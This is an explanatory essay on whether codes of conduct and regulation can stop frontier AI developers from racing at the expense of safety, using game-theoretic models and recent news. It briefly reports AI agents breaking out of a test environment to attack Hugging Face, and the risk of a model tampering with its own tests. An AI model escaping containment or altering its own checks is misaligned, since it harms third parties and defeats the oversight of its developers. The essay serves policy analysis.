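# Codes of conduct and regulation for AI developers as a way to stop firms racing at the expense of safety

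## Why competing AI developers may neglect safety

A code of conduct for AI developers is a written set of practices that several companies agree to follow, whether or not a law backs it. The practices might include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or letting outsiders check the results. Lawyers use the term "soft law" for a code that no court can enforce. A company that breaks such a code may harm its reputation or lose standing among its peers, but it has not broken a statute. A binding rule comes from the law, and the state backs it with a penalty, an order or the refusal of permission. Both kinds of rule attract interest in AI because the companies that build the most capable systems compete on speed, and a company that would like to be careful may fear that its rivals will not be.

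The competing companies are frontier developers, firms that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Four advocacy groups sued five of them in San Francisco in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the developer Elon Musk founded. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them, often by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

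### What careful development costs

The usual starting point is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI. Under its definition, a system is responsibly developed if most people would tolerate its risks, given how severe the harms could be, and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. A company that tests little fails the second condition, even if its system happens to do no harm.

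Developing AI safely takes staff, money and computing power that could otherwise go into the next model. Engineers have to curate data, test the system, secure it against attack and study its likely effects on society. Some precautions also make a product less useful, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car, or require a company to give up revenue, as when it declines to build a certain kind of facial recognition.

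Safety measures often set a developer back most by delaying its releases. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that his company held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control, according to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*.

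The more a developer gains by being first, the more a delay hurts it. If being first were worth little, developers would have little reason to race. An early entrant can tie customers to its product and hire scarce talent before others do. But Askell and colleagues describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, and concede that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's research for free.

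The history of AI suggests that speed gives firms an advantage even though no firm wins for good. Google declared an internal "code red" in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* points out that the roles had reversed three years later, when OpenAI declared a code red over a Google model. This looks like what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race, in which firms try to stay ahead but there is no finish line. In such a race, the leader has more reason to trade safety for speed when the second firm is close behind.

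### Customers, courts and regulators

Carmakers fit working brakes without needing an agreement with each other, because few people would buy a car without them, injured people could sue, and regulators would keep the car off the road. Askell and colleagues argue that these three incentives (the market, liability law and regulation) are each weaker for AI companies than for firms in older industries.

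The market encourages safety only if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Few buyers of AI systems can, just as few airline passengers can inspect aviation software. The developer may not know either, because nobody can yet examine a neural network and predict how it will behave in every case. This was true in 2019, and it remains true despite better tests, because the models have improved too. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that "confidently ruling out" certain dangerous levels of capability was becoming harder, and that the model had become too capable for all the company's current tests of hacking skill.

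Liability gives a firm a financial reason to prevent harm by making it pay for the harm it does. But much of the harm from AI may fall on people who never bought it, in ways that are hard to trace to one company. A very large accident may also cause more damage than the company could pay for, and because a firm can lose no more than it owns, it has too little reason to guard against damage beyond that amount. Lawsuits have nonetheless become a more serious threat since 2019. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for one week and that Altman overruled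 safety staff who wanted more time.

Regulation can take effect before anyone gets hurt. Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI in 2019, and they doubted it would be easy to introduce, since officials would need a detailed grasp of the technology, companies could move abroad, and rules might arrive too late. This part of their account is now the most outdated. California has an AI safety law, and Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer.

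Later events have given more support to their worry about information. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without certain safeguards. OpenAI replied that its own rules required those safeguards only for a model capable of long-range autonomy, which this one had not shown. But the company also said that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on proxy tests, according to Fortune (2026). An outsider who wants to enforce such a rule has the same problem measuring it.

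Market pressure also has little effect on models that a company has not yet released, because customers can punish a product only once it is on sale. The 2019 paper does not dwell on this weakness, but some of the most serious recent harm came before release. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models that were not on sale broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. Staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI now fear that their unreleased models are too unsafe to release, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

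### Price wars and races to the bottom

Weak incentives alone would give every developer a reason to spend too little on safety, and competition can reduce that spending further. Suppose two firms each plan to test a new model for eight weeks. One cuts its testing to four weeks to launch first. The other sees or expects this and does the same. They launch in the same order as originally planned, but with half the testing. Both would have preferred to test for eight weeks, but a firm that did so alone would have let its rival launch first.

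This is a race to the bottom, which is a kind of collective action problem. In such problems, all would gain if all cooperated, but each has reason not to, or fears that the others will not. That alone does not justify stopping the race. In a price war, for example, sellers would all earn more if they all kept prices high, but they undercut each other and lose as a group. The public gains because buyers save what sellers lose, and competition law exists partly to stop firms from avoiding this kind of competition.

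When firms compete by cutting safety, some of the harm falls on people outside the sale, as it does when factories compete by polluting. Askell and colleagues are therefore concerned only with races that leave safety below both what is best for society and what the companies themselves would choose. They also explain that drug companies, which profit from reaching the market early, do not generally race in this way because regulation, lawsuits and lost customers already make safety failures expensive. This raises the minimum level of safety at which they can profit.

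AI companies apparently see themselves as caught in such a race, Martin wrote in September 2026 in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the two companies' leaders called for a slower pace.

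### Hurried tests and hurried releases

The clearest case of shortened testing dates from April 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites a Financial Times finding that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety tests from months to days. GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of a later model, o3, had days. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless". In its response, OpenAI did not deny that testing was shorter. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the time that automated tests save. The Decoder also reports a former employee's objection that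 OpenAI tested intermediate versions of its models, which the company described as nearly identical to the final ones. It is harder to tell whether the tests got worse, since a days-long automated test may catch more than a slow manual one.

The second case is clearer evidence of a rushed release than of neglected safety. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told staff on December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3, that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve the chatbot. The Verge then reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in the month, and the model came out on December 11. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve it, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

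OpenAI denied that the model was a response to Gemini. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red "helps with the release" but was not the reason for its timing. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) also quotes her as saying that the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed "the safety protocols". Outside customers had tried the model for several weeks, which suggests that OpenAI had finished it before the code red. None of the reports shows that anyone skipped a safety test.

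In a third case, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned OpenAI executives that the company was not doing enough to secure its models. Executives told them that tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to meet release dates, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If the account is right, the deadlines affected a safety decision, though they may have had causes other than competition.

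Anthropic, like OpenAI, has worked in a hurry. In February 2026 it disclosed that its staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to repair the software that tested the same model. A model with bad aims could in principle have tampered with its own tests. Anthropic judged the risk small, partly because it had found no sign of such aims. This reasoning is a little circular because some of the evidence came through the same software, although outside testers also examined the model.

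### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real", but argues that firms can also compete to be safe, in a "Race to the Top". One way this happens is that a company publishes a safety technique and others adopt it. Another is through hiring. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few recruits have done so, Amodei reports, those companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

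The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, and an employer that loses several of them for the same reason will notice. Researchers may also be better able than ordinary customers to judge whether a safety practice is any good. But recruits can reward only what they can see from outside. They can read a published policy, but they mostly can't see how many days testers had or how well a test environment was isolated, which were the issues in the cases above.

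Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Amodei's story about recruits comes from an interested party, and he does not say what X was or which rival adopted it. Better evidence would be a dated record showing that one firm adopted a named practice, candidates or customers cited it, and rivals then adopted it before any law or public scandal gave them another reason to. The practice should require some sacrifice, and firms should keep to it the next time they compete closely over a release. Delaying Mythos for four months was a sacrifice, but it shows only that one firm held back. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the Hugging Face attack and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so public pressure explains that delay at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

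Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators might be a fairer test of whether rivals copy a company's unilateral safety commitment. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent assessors continuing, employee-like access inside the company. But the White House has since advocated similar steps across the industry, so it will be hard to tell whether a rival that follows is copying Anthropic or responding to the White House.

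### What a shared rule could add

A shared rule can help each firm predict what the others will do, which example alone does poorly. Developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that competitors will too, according to *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the paper by Askell and colleagues. In what economists call an assurance problem, a firm wants to be careful and holds back only for fear that its competitors will not be. Credible information about what they will do may be enough to change its decision.

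Codes of conduct and regulation also need to penalize carelessness, which matters for any firm that would cut corners even if it knew that everyone else was being careful. The penalty may be a fine, expulsion from an industry body or the loss of a market. OpenAI gives the example of a European directive that required electronics makers to stop using lead solder in products sold in the EU. A manufacturer that kept using lead lost the European market, so its rivals had little to fear from its cheating. Developers that accept such a rule still compete on everything else.

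## How a shared rule changes the choice between speed and safety

Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to develop a model carefully or rush it, and neither knows what the other will choose. If both are careful, each earns 3 (say, in billions of dollars). If both rush, they still finish at the same time, but with worse products, and each earns 2. If only one rushes, it reaches the market first and earns 4, while its careful rival earns 1.

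| The firm's own choice | Earnings if the rival is careful | Earnings if the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 1 |
| Rush | 4 | 2 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm earns 1 more by rushing. Both firms therefore rush and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if neither had rushed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known collective action problem.

Even a firm that was certain its rival would be careful would still rush, because it would get 4 by rushing and only 3 by being careful. A penalty can change that choice. Suppose a firm that rushes is detected with probability d and then loses F. The average loss from rushing is dF, so a firm expects 4 − dF if it rushes alone and 2 − dF if its rival rushes too. Once dF exceeds 1, a firm does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch one rusher in five (d = 0.2), the penalty has to exceed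 5.

That penalty is more than the lone rusher's total earnings. At this rate of detection, firms would keep rushing even if the regulator confiscated the earnings from every rushed model it caught. If inspectors caught half of all rushers, a penalty just above 2 would be enough to deter them.

### When information is enough

Now change one number. Suppose a lone rusher earns 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers have become wary of hurried releases. Care is now the best reply to a careful rival (3 against 2.5), but rushing is still the best reply to a rival that rushes (2 against 1). Each firm's choice depends on what it expects. If q is the probability that the rival will be careful, care pays when

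3q + 1(1 − q) > 2.5q + 2(1 − q),

which simplifies to q > 2/3. A firm that puts the chance at 60% will rush, and the same firm will be careful if good evidence raises its estimate to 70%. Nobody has to be fined. This is the assurance problem, which game theorists also call a stag hunt.

A penalty still helps, and it can be smaller than in the prisoner's dilemma. An expected penalty of 0.5 lowers how confident a firm must be that others will choose safety, from two-thirds to one-third. If one in five firms that rush is caught, the actual penalty has to be 2.5, compared with more than 5 in the prisoner's dilemma.

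So it matters which game AI developers are in. If they face an assurance problem, a code that only lets each firm see what the others are doing might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm would still gain by breaking that code while the others kept it. As Askell and colleagues note, any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the assurance problem, but the reverse is not true. This is a reason to include penalties in a rule when nobody is sure which game the firms are playing.

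Firms' statements cannot settle whether they face an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI were both unwilling to slow down in 2026 without some assurance about the other, which is how firms in an assurance problem would behave. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to talk the same way, since it earns 4 if its rival believes it and 2 if not. Even in the assurance problem, a firm that has already decided to rush gains by persuading its rival to be careful, earning 2.5 instead of 2. Such statements are therefore weak evidence unless the firm gives something up by making them or outsiders can check them.

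Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can turn it into something like the other game. Suppose the two firms meet repeatedly, and each will respond to a single rush by rushing in every later round. Cheating then gains a firm 1 today and loses it 1 in each round that follows. If the chance of another round is always above one-half, a firm that cheats can expect to lose more than it gains. Askell and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, and warn that their one-shot examples make cooperation look harder than it is. They add that a little forgiveness is useful, because otherwise one misread action could start a lasting spiral of distrust. But the argument works only if each firm can see what the other did in the last round, and if no single round is so valuable that winning it ends the contest.

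### Five ways to make care more attractive

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is a firm's belief about whether its rival will cooperate, and the other four correspond to the four cells of the payoff table. The numbers below start from the assurance problem, in which a firm needs to be at least two-thirds confident that its rival will cooperate before it does so itself.

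| Factor | What changes | Example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The firm's belief that its rival will be careful | Rises from 60% to 70% | Still 2/3, but the firm now passes it |
| Shared upside | Earnings when both are careful | Rise from 3 to 3.5 | Falls to 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Earnings of a lone careful firm | Rise from 1 to 1.5 | Falls to 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Earnings of a lone rusher | Fall from 2.5 to 2 | Falls to 1/2 |
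| Shared downside | Earnings when both rush | Fall from 2 to 1.5 | Falls to 1/2 |

Most real measures affect more than one row. Customers who pay extra for safe products raise both payoffs to being careful. Regulation and liability lower both payoffs to rushing, as the penalty F did above. When the two leading firms are close, a firm that rushes alone gains more. Each firm also trusts the other less, because it knows the other feels the same temptation.

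Trust and incentives also reinforce each other. If a firm learns that its rival now has less to gain from rushing, it has reason to trust the rival more, and the rival can reason the same way about the firm. This is why Askell and colleagues give so much weight to openness about intentions and conduct. For the same reason, one visible lapse can quickly damage the relationship between two developers.

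Making the outcome worse for all firms if they all rush encourages them to take care, but it also means more harm to everyone if they rush anyway. In the original prisoner's dilemma, raising a firm's trust in the other from 60% to 100% does not change its decision, and the payoffs have to change before more trust can have an effect.

### More rivals, more hostility and more knowledge

The payoff table has only two firms and a fixed danger from rushing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much danger a group of competing teams would choose. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, µ, and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that it succeeds rather than causing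 a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of beating the others. It also makes disaster slightly more likely if it wins, but with n equally placed teams, its chance of winning is only about 1/n. The two effects balance when each team's safety level is µ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness. Greater enmity (e) reduces safety because it raises the value of beating the others.

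If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader cuts its safety until the second team has no reason to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and sets its safety at s. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety below s by more than Δ, which gives it a chance of success just under s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, where e is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore holds back only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to that level. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster.

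For µ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, five teams can be safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. When enmity and µ are both low, a race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

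In the model behind this result, the danger comes from developers knowing about each other's capabilities, whereas in the assurance problem it helps them to know how careful their rivals are. A good code of conduct would therefore spread information about safety and reveal little about capability. That is hard to do in AI, because a developer's published safety tests reveal both how thoroughly it tested a model and what the model can do. But developers already know a lot about each other's released models. OpenAI, for example, declared its code red of December 2025 over a Google model that anyone could try. Since capabilities are mostly no longer secret, at least for products on sale, a code that adds information about safety risks less by revealing them.

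Armstrong and colleagues do not let teams make binding promises in their model, but they suggest that building trust and working on joint projects could reduce enmity between teams, and that agreements might move teams away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

### How much risk justifies a rule

Someone has to judge whether the danger is great enough to justify a rule that slows everyone down. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to make that judgement, using a model of a race between developers. In each round, a safe developer pays a small amount for precautions and completes one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The firms also share a modest income from their current products in each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. With probability p, an unsafe developer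 suffers a setback or disaster that wipes out everything it has won.

In the main example of a short race, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round. Income from current products is 4 per round and precautions cost 1, both small enough to ignore next to the prize. Payoffs here are scaled so that two safe firms, which share the prize, earn 1 each. Two unsafe firms also share the prize but finish s times sooner, which multiplies their payoff by s because the model averages winnings over the length of the race. They keep the prize with probability 1 − p, so each has an expected payoff of s(1 − p). A lone unsafe firm takes the whole prize, so its expected payoff is twice that, 2s(1 − p), and its safe rival gets nothing.

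| The firm's own strategy | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones when 1 > s(1 − p), which is the same as p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether firms will end up developing safely is a separate question. In an evolutionary model, players tend to copy whoever is earning more, and occasionally try something else, rather than working out the best strategy in advance. In a large population, safe development is more likely to displace unsafe development than the reverse if it earns more than unsafe development against an even mix of the two. Adding up each row of the table gives the condition 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

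If cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, firms rush and are collectively better off for it. Above 78%, cutting corners endangers a firm's own winnings so much that safety spreads without intervention. Between the two, firms would all be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe development spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that a rule to enforce safety improves matters only there.

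These percentages are the chance that a careless developer loses its winnings, whether through a failed product or a catastrophe. They also depend on s. If carelessness makes a firm only 10% faster, the zone runs from about 9% to 70%. The lower boundary drops because care now takes so little extra time that even a modest risk justifies it. The upper boundary hardly moves because a firm that is slightly faster still takes the whole prize. Speeding up safety work therefore strengthens the case for a rule.

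The dilemma zone contains both of the games described earlier. With s = 1.5 and a 60% risk, a lone unsafe firm earns 1.2 against a safe rival, more than the 1 it would earn by being safe, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a 70% risk it earns only 0.9, and the firms face a demanding assurance problem, since each would have to be about 82% sure that the other would be safe. The switch comes at a risk of two-thirds, so for most of the zone information alone would not be enough.

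Adding competitors widens the zone. With five teams, the number of frontier developers named in the San Francisco lawsuit, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94% because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones. The lower threshold stays at 33%.

Han and colleagues also test whether repetition leads firms to act safely. They add a strategy that starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move. This kind of reciprocity works well in most repeated games, but it makes no difference here because a firm that starts rushing one round late still loses the race. It also hardly matters if inspectors sometimes catch an unsafe firm and take away its income for that round. The firm loses only its share of that round's 4 (2.4 against a safe rival, if s = 1.5) and keeps its place in a race for a prize of 10,000. A fine based on current sales would have the same weakness if developers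 were competing for something much larger.

If the prize is remote and firms live mainly on their current income, however, reciprocity does work, and may make them too cautious. With the same income and costs, and no inspections, the copying strategy spreads once the risk passes 25%, although the firms would earn more by being unsafe until it reaches 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this case.

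So a lot depends on how developers see the contest. Since 2022 it has looked more like a long race for current income than a race for one decisive prize. But a developer that expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, may believe that such a prize is close, and will act on that belief, right or wrong.

### When penalties do harm

When s = 1.5 and the risk is only 10%, two unsafe firms earn 1.35 each, and a rule that forced them to be safe would reduce this to 1, a loss of about a quarter. The formal argument about over-regulation is that a penalty that works well in the dilemma zone also slows firms down when the risk is below that zone, where they were right to hurry.

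*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) shows how the choice between speed and safety could change even without a regulator. In its model, a safe firm can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, though this also slows the safe firm. It might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to work with it. If each punishment slows both firms by one step per round, the upper edge of the dilemma zone falls from 78% to about 60%. If it halts both firms, the zone disappears. This is unusual, since in most models of cooperation a punishment has to hurt the offender much more than the punisher. In a race, even a sanction that badly harms the punisher can work because it stops the unsafe firm from reaching the prize.

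Punishment causes trouble when it slows a rival a lot but barely slows the firm that imposes it. That firm will win the race and others will copy it, so punishers take over even where the risk is low. A developer could plausibly report its competitors' lapses to gain this advantage.

Rewards carry less of this danger. In the same study, a firm can reward a safe rival by helping it go faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. This does no harm when the risk is low, because unsafe firms lose nothing. But it improves safety only if the help speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver, and firms that accept help without giving any always do better than those that give it. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when a technology's risk is still unknown, and strong sanctions when people can tell early that the risk is high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

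In these papers, an outcome is collectively better if the competing firms earn more on average. Harm to anyone else does not count, so the results are not a general case against strict rules for AI. In the example with a 10% risk, the gain from hurrying would vanish if the harm to outsiders from a disaster exceeded about 2.3 times the value of the prize. In their earlier study of the race, Han and colleagues find that the two thresholds for a short race stay the same when a disaster also hits safe competitors, but this still leaves out harm to people outside the race. The models also leave out what customers gain from getting useful products sooner, which would count in favor of speed.

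### Pledges that firms can refuse

A regulator who knew both s and p could apply penalties only where they help, but nobody knows either number precisely for a new AI system. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose a way around this. Before the race begins, each firm may pledge to develop its system safely. If both firms pledge, the commitment is binding, and a firm that breaks it faces a sanction from its rival or from an outside institution. A firm that declines to pledge is not punished, whatever it does.

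A voluntary pledge can restrain firms because a firm willing to sign will rush if its rival refuses, so refusing wins no advantage. Two firms that pledge and keep their word each get a payoff of 1, while a firm that refuses always faces a rushing rival and gets s(1 − p). Pledging is therefore better whenever 1 > s(1 − p), which is exactly the condition under which safety is better for both firms. When the risk is low, refusing is better, and firms rush as they should. Firms make the right choice in both cases without a regulator having to measure anything.

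With a pledge, firms agree to act safely before anyone has a lead, whereas copying a rival's behavior during the race came too late to help. But firms may be tempted to sign and then cheat, because a cheat facing a trusting rival can take the whole prize. In the simulations, sanctions that slowed a cheat by one step per round and set the punisher back 0.3 of a step kept safety high across the dilemma zone. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Sanctions from an institution produced similar results, and milder ones led to more unsafe behavior. Han and colleagues conclude that the sanction is essential, and that their proposal is closer to enforceable law than to an ordinary voluntary code.

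They also report similar levels of safety in a version where willing firms stay safe even if no deal forms, so the result does not rest entirely on the threat to rush. A more serious limitation is that the pledges are between two firms. If four of five developers sign and the fifth refuses, the four can rush in response, which lets one refusal undo the whole agreement, or they can stay safe and risk losing to the fifth. The paper leaves agreements among larger groups to future work.

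### Minimum standards for providers and their customers

In the races described above, each developer builds and sells a finished product. In practice, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic often provides a general model that other firms adapt for medicine, travel or customer service. A legislator can impose a minimum safety standard on the provider, the firms that adapt the model, or both.

The choice can decide whether the standard works at all, according to Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their simplest model, a provider makes a product safe to some level, and then a specialist firm adds more safety. Each pays the square of the amount it adds. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and this example assumes the firms split it equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each receives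 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, leaving a profit of about 0.19.

Suppose the law requires the specialist, but not the provider, to reach a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds that level, but the provider can now add no safety itself and rely on the law to make the specialist reach 0.4. The specialist stops there, with a profit of just 0.04. The provider has no costs and earns 0.2, slightly more than before. The standard has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.4. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one above 0.5 raises it. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this simple model where the two firms share revenue, some weak standard will lower safety.

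A standard on both firms can do much better. If it requires the provider to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. A voluntary agreement could not have achieved this, because once the provider had invested, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and earn about 0.31, leaving the provider with 0.125. The law makes the specialist's promise believable, and both firms would be willing to pay something for that. This may partly explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation, though they can also have less admirable reasons.

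*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak standards, using a more detailed model in which minimum standards do not backfire. One provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot. Accidents cost the agencies money, so each has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied. If the target is 10 and the provider supplies 6, each agency adds 4. A standard of 8 for the finished product changes nothing, because the product already reaches 10. A standard of 12 makes the agencies add more, and the provider never responds by doing less. A standard for the provider's own model also raises total safety, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

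Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simpler costs in the earlier model and to its lighter treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events also seems important. In the earlier model, the firms agree how to split the revenue before either invests, so a provider can neglect safety and keep its share. In the newer one, they bargain over the fee after the provider has invested, so customers pay less for a product that leaves them more work. Which model is closer to reality will vary by contract, and a legislator who is unsure can avoid the problem by setting standards for both the provider and its customers.

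Strict standards have drawbacks in the newer model too. They cut profits, and severe ones may lead agencies to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little even for the industry's own interests, because it pays for all the investment in its model but collects only part of the benefit. Its customers would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but they bargain with it one at a time. A subsidy to the provider could correct this underinvestment.

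Both models help in deciding where to place a standard, but neither includes a second provider, so they cannot be used to predict whether the standard would stop two frontier developers from racing each other. Tsoy also sets aside catastrophic risks and deals with lesser failures, such as a chatbot that gives bad legal advice.

### What the models assume away

All of these models assume that firms know what being careful means, and in the payoff tables a firm is either careful or not, with no room for dispute. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that care comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without intending to, and that it may be unclear whether a rival has kept an agreement. The dispute over whether OpenAI's own rules covered GPT-5.3-Codex is an example of the last problem.

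The models also make enforcement too easy. Tsoy assumes that it is perfect, and Laufer and colleagues assume that firms always comply or withdraw. In the races with sanctions, firms recognize unsafe conduct as soon as they see it. In practice, finding out what happens inside a rival's laboratory is much harder. None of the models include a regulator who makes mistakes or firms that lobby for rules that favor them.

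The firms in these models are nearly interchangeable. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, some firms are more capable than others, but all have the same goals and face the same dangers. Han and colleagues simulate 100 players that copy one another's successes over a long period. In reality, only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. They have different owners and sources of money, and they may not get many chances to learn from a disaster.

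Some of the assumptions make the problem look worse than it is. In the evolutionary race, a disaster destroys both the careless firm's winnings and the prize, so the safe rival gets nothing. In reality, the rival would often take over the market. If it always did, firms would have more reason to be careful, and the upper edge of the dilemma zone at s = 1.5 would fall from 78% to about 54%. Other assumptions make the problem look milder than it is. The models treat a company as a single decision-maker that weighs the danger correctly, but staff who see a risk may fail to persuade the executives who set the release date, as reportedly happened to two OpenAI employees before the attack on Hugging Face.

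## Voluntary codes that AI companies have signed

In the pledge model of Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, firms kept their pledges because they would be punished for breaking them. The codes that AI companies have signed carry no formal sanction, and in most cases nobody is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken one. Any restraint these codes impose must therefore come from something other than formal punishment.

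### How a code can work without legal force

A voluntary code can at least describe what careful development involves. Developers that want to match their rivals' precautions need to know which precautions count. Journalists and investors can also compare companies more easily against a common baseline than when each company follows its own rules.

A company's signature can also be evidence that it is careful, if careless companies are less willing to sign. Suppose that, in the assurance problem, a firm is careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be, and it starts out 60% sure. If careless firms are as willing to sign as careful ones, the rival's signature leaves that estimate at 60%, and the firm still rushes. But suppose the code requires signatories to admit outside inspectors, and half of careless firms would refuse to sign for that reason. Out of 100 possible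 rivals, 60 are careful and sign, 20 are careless and sign, and 20 are careless and refuse. The chance that a rival that has signed is careful is now 60 in 80, or 75%, which is high enough for the firm to be careful too. A signature is therefore stronger evidence when the code would inconvenience careless firms more.

A company that breaks a public promise may also damage its reputation and lose recruits, investors or the goodwill of officials. Like fines, these losses can deter breaches, but they have to be larger when outsiders discover breaches less often.

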